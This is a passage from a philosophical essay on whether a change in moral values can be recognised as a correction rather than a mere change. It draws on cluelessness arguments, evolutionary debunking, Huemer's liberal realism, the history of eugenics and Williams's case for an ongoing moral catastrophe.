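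Mogensen describes another problem, due to the philosopher Adam Elga. One bet pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. A second bet pays $15 if it doesn't rain and loses $10 if it does. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But if someone can say only that the chance of rain is between 30% and 70%, each bet has an expected value between −$2.50 and +$7.50. The rule then permits them to refuse the first bet and, a moment later, the second. For the same reason, a package of corrections whose risks offset each other could be worth making even if no single correction clearly is.

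### Consequences nobody has thought of

The calculations so far assume that the members know what could happen and lack only the probabilities. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that people know much less. Nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes, and others are known only by a description such as "the town becomes more generous", which covers many different futures. He therefore considers every plausible way of filling in the details, and counts one option as better only if it has a higher expected value under all of them.

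DiGiovanni doesn't accept that the outcomes nobody has imagined cancel out. An unexpected drawback is evidence about what else reformers may have missed, so once they discover one, they can't keep treating the rest as neutral. The outcomes people do imagine aren't a fair sample either, because reformers think more readily of benefits when they are keen and of dangers when they are nervous.

He also distinguishes doubts about a plan's goal from doubts about whether the plan will achieve it without harmful side effects. These doubts compound. Suppose there is a 60% chance that wider concern for children does good in the long run, and a 60% chance that the members' campaign widens concern instead of provoking a backlash that narrows it. The campaign does good if both guesses are right or both are wrong, so with equal stakes its chance of doing good is 36% + 16%, or 52%. A third guess with a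 60% chance of being right would reduce this to 50.4%.

In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other based on an impartial comparison of their total consequences. People can still have other reasons to be honest or compassionate, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters. He also thinks the argument doesn't apply to much simpler problems, because people understand their mechanisms better and less often discover that an apparent benefit was a harm.

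DiGiovanni's conclusion depends on how wide the ranges are. If the members could narrow the campaign's chance to between 51% and 53%, they would still have a reason to go ahead despite the imprecision. *Should you go with your best guess?*, which defends indeterminate beliefs, acknowledges that accepting them doesn't by itself imply large changes in priorities. DiGiovanni has good reasons to think that the ranges are wide for effects centuries away, but how wide is a matter of judgement.

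*A case for ignoring unawareness* recommends relying on simple, robust arguments. DiGiovanni responds to proposals of this kind that people need some reason to think such arguments track the actual consequences. The dispute is far from settled, and Tremlett and Aldred (*Announcing*, June 2026) offered a prize of up to $50,000 for an original solution to cluelessness or a decisive criticism of DiGiovanni's argument.

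### Robust values, reversible steps and inaction

Some changes in values might do good in almost any future. For example, people who become more honest or more willing to change their minds may benefit whether their society is rich or poor. If a correction has better results in every possible case, the probabilities don't matter, and even the maximality rule favours making it.

People can check only the cases they have thought of. Suppose a correction gains 1, 2, 3 or 5 units in four equally likely futures, but there is a 10% chance of a fifth future that nobody has imagined. A loss of 25 units in that future would outweigh the expected gain from the others. Honesty has risks of this kind too, since officials who can trust each other may run a cruel government more efficiently. Looking for robust values makes a bad surprise less likely but doesn't rule one out.

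Reversible steps can help more, because they reduce the possible loss. Suppose a good change would gain 100 and a bad one would lose 100, and the members try open grants for five years before deciding whether to make them permanent. If the change is bad, they will notice, change back and lose only 10. The chance of a good change needed to break even falls from 50% to 9%. If that chance is between 40% and 60%, the expected value of the trial is between +34 and +56, so the members should go ahead under any of the four rules.

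The trial works only if the harm appears in time. If the members would notice only one in ten bad outcomes within five years, the range is −15 to +24, which is little better than with no trial. The Brussels Conference opened 102 years after the abolitionists founded their committee, so someone reviewing the campaign after 50 years would probably have called it a triumph.

A change in fundamental values is also harder to reverse than a change in spending, because the members would judge the trial by their new values. They could agree in writing beforehand on what would make them stop, but they would still have to want to honour that agreement.

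Lock-in would make this problem worse because it would leave people unable to act on what they learned, although it would make prediction easier in one respect, since fewer later events could change the outcome. Forethought holds that working to improve the long-run future makes sense only if the effects are predictable as well as lasting, and thinks some events this century could meet this condition.

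Refusing to act also has unknown effects. Keeping the old charter might cause resentment that divides the town, or it might prompt other parents to set up a better trust. This uncertainty weakens the case for the cautious rule, because the value of leaving the charter alone is no longer certain to be 0. But it doesn't give the members a reason to amend the charter. As DiGiovanni points out, having to choose doesn't show that the total consequences favour one option.

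The members could instead decide based on the effects they can foresee. DiGiovanni discusses the view that people may set aside consequences they are clueless about, and suggests that this view would favour causes with near-term benefits. On this view, if the members are right to value every child, they have a good reason to amend the charter, because the trust could help some of the other 3,000 within a few years. But they would have the same reason if the trust were going to close after ten years and have no lasting effects.

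## Telling a correction from a mere change

Suppose the members amend the charter, and 20 years later every trustee calls the amendment a great improvement. Their approval is weak evidence that it improved the charter, because by then the trustees are people who care about every child. Trustees under the old charter would have called the same amendment a betrayal, which is equally weak evidence that it was a mistake. Anyone judging a change in fundamental values must rely on some values, and the obvious candidates are the ones it removed and the ones it introduced.

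Suppose one pill makes cruel people kind, another makes kind people cruel, and both make people glad they took them. If the bottles are mixed up, nobody can tell from a recommendation which pill someone took, because everyone who takes either pill recommends it. Approval of real changes may be slightly more informative. If 95% of people approve afterwards of a change for the better, and 80% approve of a change for the worse, then hearing one person's approval should raise someone's estimate of the chance of an improvement from 50% to 54%. Objections made beforehand are no more reliable, since a cruel person might refuse the pill that would make them kind out of cruelty.

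### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses real choices of this kind in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way, such as what a durian tastes like. Some also change what people care about most, and having a child may do both. In Paul's best-known example, people have the chance to become vampires. Friends who have already become vampires say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand why. They are sincere, but they are judging by the values they now have as vampires.

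Surveying the vampires before deciding would show how satisfied people are after the change, by their new standards, but not whether those standards are worth adopting. Paul suggests that people can choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become. This may be a good reason to have a child, but a curious person would have the same reason to take an unidentified pill.

A small change in values is easier to judge than becoming a vampire, because most of the person's values stay the same. A member deciding whether to care about every child in the town still values fairness and honesty, and can ask whether those values support the change. But if the values the member leaves unquestioned are mistaken, the answer may be wrong too.

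### Whether history shows progress

Most people in rich democracies think that moral views have improved over the last few centuries. Forethought points out that these people got their values from that history, so we should expect them to prefer modern values to earlier ones. If Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be much more authoritarian, and people who held them might also think that moral views had improved.

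Michael Huemer thinks the historical record is better evidence than this. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he argues that values have become more liberal because liberalism is objectively correct. He uses "liberalism" broadly, for an outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects their dignity and opposes needless violence. He cites changes in attitudes to slavery, torture, war, women's right to vote and colonial rule. Europe's murder rate has also fallen, from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. He argues that coincidence can't explain so many changes in the same direction, over centuries and in nearly every country.

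Huemer also describes how such progress could happen without anyone seeing the whole truth. A few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice one of their society's errors. They tend to argue better than their opponents, and they are more likely to be writers, professors or political leaders, so others gradually follow them. The next generation can then correct more of the society's errors. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheism, and later reformers extended toleration to atheists.

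Forethought offers other explanations of the same trend. Liberal societies may have done better economically in an industrial age, or countries may have adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect further improvement once conditions change. Huemer objects that economic explanations need a separate coincidence for each reform, but a single cause, such as the success of rich liberal countries, could have spread many reforms together.

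Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give a different explanation in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that humans evolved to be wary of outsiders when there are signs of danger, such as disease or hostile neighbours, and can extend their concern to more people when they feel safe. Huemer considers a similar idea, that the same genes make people illiberal when survival is uncertain and liberal when they are secure. He sees no reason why evolution would have produced such genes, and notes that secure aristocrats were often oppressive. Buchanan and Powell do suggest a reason, which is that strangers could carry infections or start fights. If they are right, people may become less inclusive again when they feel threatened, even without a new argument against inclusion.

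The trend is also less uniform than Huemer suggests when he says it is hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have become less liberal. Forethought mentions the huge rise in imprisonment and the growth of factory farming, which did not exist in 1900. It adds that many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and arguing for themselves, which chickens can't do. People might also design digital minds that never complain. A process that has corrected many injustices could therefore fail to correct those whose victims can't or don't protest.

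### Eugenics

The history of eugenics is a problem for Huemer's account of how reform works. The scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883 for the improvement of human heredity. Over the following decades, many educated people came to regard it as a humane and scientific cause. Professors taught it, feminists and socialists campaigned for it alongside conservatives, and the economist John Maynard Keynes served as a director of Britain's Eugenics Society. These supporters believed they had outgrown a prejudice and begun to care about future generations.

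In 1927 the United States Supreme Court ruled eight to one that Virginia could sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had labelled feeble-minded, as they had her mother and baby daughter. Later research indicated that Buck was of normal intelligence and that her daughter had made the honour roll at school. American doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws.

Many of those who resisted were people whom reformers considered backward. Pope Pius XI condemned eugenic sterilisation in 1930, and the only judge to dissent in Buck's case was a Catholic. So for several decades the professors and writers pushed in a direction that nearly everyone now considers wrong. Huemer can reply that he claims only a long-run tendency, and that most countries eventually abandoned these laws. But someone deciding whether to support sterilisation in 1927 could not have waited to see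 the long-run result.

### The chance of an unrecognised catastrophe

Many people have thought the important moral errors were in the past. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, notes that the Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, though they still kept slaves and crucified people. Nearly every past society committed some great wrong that many of its members sincerely approved of. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that often even the victims saw nothing obviously wrong with it. Williams thinks it would be naive to assume our generation is the first to get everything right.

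He also gives an argument that doesn't depend on history. Suppose someone is 95% confident that each of 15 practices, such as legal abortion or the current level of aid to poor countries, is not a moral catastrophe. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.95^15, or about 46%. This person should therefore think it more likely than not that at least one practice is a catastrophe, even though they can't say which.

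The result depends on how the possible errors are related. If at most one of the 15 could be a catastrophe, just as criminals can't be punished both far too harshly and far too leniently, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 75%. If all 15 judgements rest on the same principle, so that they are either all right or all wrong, the chance is only 5%. Williams thinks his figures are cautious because a full list would be much longer and many errors exclude each other. He also assumes that people can be wrong about morality without knowing it, which some antirealists deny.

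Williams's argument gives people a reason to look for a correction, but not a reason to change in any particular direction. People who disagree about what is catastrophically wrong today could all accept everything he says and go on campaigning for opposite reforms.

### Values with an evolutionary history

A more general doubt concerns the values people use to judge everything else. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection has strongly influenced them. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to approach, or harmed their own young, left few descendants. People everywhere tend to value their survival, favour their children and repay those who help them. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might feel that they sometimes ought to kill another man's children. Street thinks evolution shaped basic feelings like these, which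 then influenced people's considered moral judgements.

This creates a dilemma for moral realists. They can say that evolution had nothing to do with the truths they believe in, but then trusting evolved values is like setting off for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat. Reflection can't solve this problem, because people can assess one value only by relying on others, which evolution also influenced.

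Alternatively, realists can say that evolution favoured people who recognised moral truths. Street thinks this is poor science. Parents who felt they had to feed their children had more surviving descendants whether or not the feeling was correct, so the truth adds nothing to the explanation. Street concludes that people should give up realism rather than their values.

*Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism* (Vavova 2014) compares two reasons for doubting that a wall is green. A sceptic says that anyone's senses might deceive them, but has done no tests. An optometrist has test results suggesting that this particular person confuses blue with green. Most people ignore the sceptic, but they shouldn't ignore the optometrist. Vavova thinks an evolutionary argument is interesting only if it resembles the optometrist's, by giving evidence that moral beliefs are *probably* mistaken.

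In reply, Thomas Nagel rejects the evolutionary explanation of moral judgement because he is so confident of realism. Ronald Dworkin, also a realist, is willing to say that people's moral beliefs are true by luck. Vavova thinks these replies are no better than telling an optometrist that you are sure the wall is green, or that you happened to guess right this time.

David Enoch's more careful reply is that evolution selected for attitudes that help people survive, and because survival is generally good, those attitudes tend to be at least roughly right. This explains how evolution could have led people towards moral truths without their needing to detect them. But the argument he is answering also calls into question the belief that survival is good. Klenk's *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* sets out both sides of this objection. Relying on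 a belief that is under suspicion seems circular, but people may be unable to explain why any kind of belief is reliable, even beliefs about mathematics, without assuming that some beliefs of that kind are true.

Vavova suggests that debunkers also have to assume something about morality. They say that evolution favored reproduction and that moral truth is about something else, but they can know this only if they already know roughly what morality is about. If they assume nothing about morality, they can't show that evolution led people away from the truth. This seems a strong answer to the claim that most moral beliefs are wrong. However, Koon (2021) argues that the debunking argument is fairly secure if people should match their confidence to the evidence about their own reliability.

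Such a broad argument has limited use for the members of the mutual society. It casts doubt on favouring one's own children, but also on caring about children at all, so it doesn't support either wording of the charter. Huemer uses evolution more selectively. He thinks it explains why people favour their own group, whereas the idea that everyone matters equally goes against what evolution would lead us to expect and seems to come from reasoning. But an idea can go against evolved feelings, as the teachings of celibate sects do, and still be wrong.

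### Five possible tests

If no neutral judge is available, people might still look for features that corrections tend to have and other changes lack.

One sign that a change is a correction is that it removes a factual error or a contradiction. This test works well against Virginia's case for sterilising Carrie Buck, which relied on a false claim about her family. But there is usually more than one way to remove a contradiction. A member of a society who thinks only members' children matter, but pities a sick child outside it, could become consistent by losing the pity. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes appealed to consistency in his ruling against Buck, arguing that if the state could ask its best citizens to die in war and could require vaccination, it could also sterilise people.

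People could also check whether they reach the same conclusion when they hear the arguments in a different order. This would expose the philosophers whose support for a principle depended on which trolley case they read first, but it would not expose a deep prejudice like Aristotle's. He thought it could be just to hunt people in order to enslave them, and he would probably have thought so whichever argument he heard first. A full check is also impractical, since ten arguments can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

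Agreement between people who started from different premises is stronger evidence that a change was a correction, provided they reached it independently. Quakers who relied on scripture and French philosophers who relied on natural rights both came to condemn slavery. Eugenics also attracted both socialists and conservatives, in countries as different as Sweden and Japan, but its supporters had read many of the same authors and gone to the same conferences, so their agreement counts for less. Favouritism towards one's own group is a harder case, because people in distant societies have shown it without copying each other. If evolution gave them all the same bias, then shared ancestry explains their agreement, which is no evidence about who matters.

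Approval from both the earlier and the later standpoint does not reliably show that a change in values is a correction. A man who wishes he cared more about his stepson, and comes to love him, approves of the change both before and after. But so might someone who joins a violent sect hoping to stop caring about outsiders, and then does stop. Requiring both approvals can also rule out good changes, since many slave owners would have refused any change that made them abolitionists.

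Requiring approval from both standpoints also works badly for a long series of small changes. Locke rejected tolerating atheists, but he might have accepted it if he had moved there one step at a time from tolerating other Protestants. Each generation can approve of a slight change both before and after making it, and their descendants can still end up with values that the first generation would have hated. Huemer expects such steps to lead to good values, but they could pass the test whatever values they led to.

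Finally, a better view might explain why the earlier one seemed right. Astronomers who say the Earth moves can explain that it feels still because everything around us moves with it. Someone who opposes slavery can explain that slave owners defended it because they profited from it and had grown up with it. But such explanations are easy to invent. Supporters of eugenics attributed their opponents' doubts to sentimentality and superstition, and a slave owner could have said the same of abolitionists. The explanation is useful only if there is evidence for it that doesn't depend on accepting the new view, such as evidence that people who stood to lose money were more likely to defend slavery.

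Passing all the tests provides more confidence when the tests can fail independently. Suppose a correction has an 80% chance of passing each test and a mistake has a 40% chance. Passing one test raises the probability that a change is a correction from 50% to 67%, and passing five independent tests raises it to 97%. But if the same prejudice would let a bad change pass all five, passing them all is no stronger evidence than passing one. Supporters of eugenics would probably have thought that their reform passed every test, because they judged the results by their shared assumptions.

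### Checking the value and checking its effects

Suppose the members amend the charter, and careful records over the next ten years show that the trust has paid for 400 operations on other people's children and cancelled music lessons for 30 members' children. Everyone accepts the figures, but a member who supported the amendment calls this a success and one who opposed it calls it a failure. The members can use the records to check whether the trust did what its supporters predicted, but they can't conclude from these or any other results that other people's children matter unless they already have some value by which to judge the results.

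Philip Kitcher's account of moral progress comes closest to making values testable by their effects. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he treats ethics as a human invention for dealing with the conflicts that arise when people fail to respond to one another's wishes. A moral code improves by handling these conflicts better, much as a tool can improve even if no perfect tool exists. On this view, ending slavery was progress because it removed a serious failure to respond to what enslaved people wanted. An observer could in principle check whether such failures become less common.

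But someone still has to decide which conflicts matter and what counts as solving them. A ruler could reduce conflict by teaching the lowest caste to be content, and the records might show a long and genuine peace. Kitcher can object that the caste's wishes should have counted from the start, and in later work he requires discussion that includes everyone affected. Most readers will agree, but that is because they already value the people he wants to include.

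Results can still change people's values less directly. A member who voted against the amendment may visit the clinic and find that he can no longer wish the money had gone on music lessons. He has learned something about what he cares about, and may revise the rest of his values to fit. But he might have reacted less strongly to a more distant or less appealing child, so his reaction is one more judgement to weigh and cannot settle the matter by itself.

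### What "correction" can mean without moral facts

Antirealists can say that some changes in values are better than others. Street describes a view on which a person has a reason to do something if they would judge that they do in reflective equilibrium. On this view, people can be wrong about their reasons, because their current judgments may differ from the ones they would reach in that state. Maria used to give less weight to foreign children. If that conflicted with values she would keep on reflection, it was a mistake, and stopping corrected her values by a standard she already held.

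This gives "correction" a clear but limited meaning. If Tom would keep his discount after reflecting on it, he has nothing to correct, although Maria can still oppose him. The same is true of a tyrant who enjoys cruelty and whose values are perfectly consistent.

Other antirealists, such as Simon Blackburn, think that calling a change an improvement expresses approval of it rather than describing a fact. They can admit that they might be wrong, in the sense that their views might change if they became better informed or more sensitive. Andy Egan objected in *Quasi-Realism and Fundamental Moral Error* (2007) that this leaves out one kind of error. On this account, someone with a moral belief that no such improvement would change can't make sense of the idea that it is mistaken, though they can easily say this about somebody else's belief. A realist can worry that their values are wrong and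 would survive every test, but for an antirealist of this kind there may be no such error to worry about.

### Acting without proof

Nobody has proved that the members' old values were right either, so waiting for proof before changing anything favours the values they already have. They could instead act on how likely they think each view is. Suppose the trustees can treat either 10 children of members or 40 children of non-members. If only members' children matter, the first option is worth 10 and the second is worth nothing. If all children matter equally, the options are worth 10 and 40. Treating the 40 has the higher expected value if there is more than a 25% chance that all children matter equally.

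Trustees who think there is a 30% chance that the other children matter could therefore help them while still believing that they probably don't. This differs from correcting the trustees' values, because they would change their choice back if they became more confident in the old view. Weighing the two views this way also requires putting them on the same scale. That is simple here because both give a member's child a value of 1, but it is harder for the bounded and unbounded views of the future.

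Williams accepts that people can sometimes guard against a possible wrong in this way, such as by giving up animal products in case animals matter. But he thinks the approach has limits, because some possible errors lie in opposite directions. A country may be fighting too many wars or failing to rescue people from tyrants, and no choice guards against both errors. Money spent avoiding one catastrophe also can't be spent avoiding another, and nobody can take precautions against an error they have never thought of.

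Williams therefore recommends preparing for errors in general. He thinks societies should support research and public debate that might reveal what they are doing wrong, save money to pay for reforms and compensation, and make their laws easier to change. In 1861 the United States Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently prevented the federal government from abolishing slavery, but too few states ratified it. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, since they might have turned out to be wrong. He prefers laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them.

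This advice is useful to people who don't know which of their values need correcting, but it favours some values over others. Williams is willing to consider giving up some privacy and comfort to speed up intellectual progress, and he admits that such measures might be wrong. Flexible laws also make it easier to abandon a good value. State legislatures adopted compulsory sterilisation quickly because little stopped them, and a rigid constitutional ban on operating on people without their consent would have protected Carrie Buck. Expiry dates may therefore suit a trust's spending rules better than they suit protections against a majority that is confident it has made moral progress.
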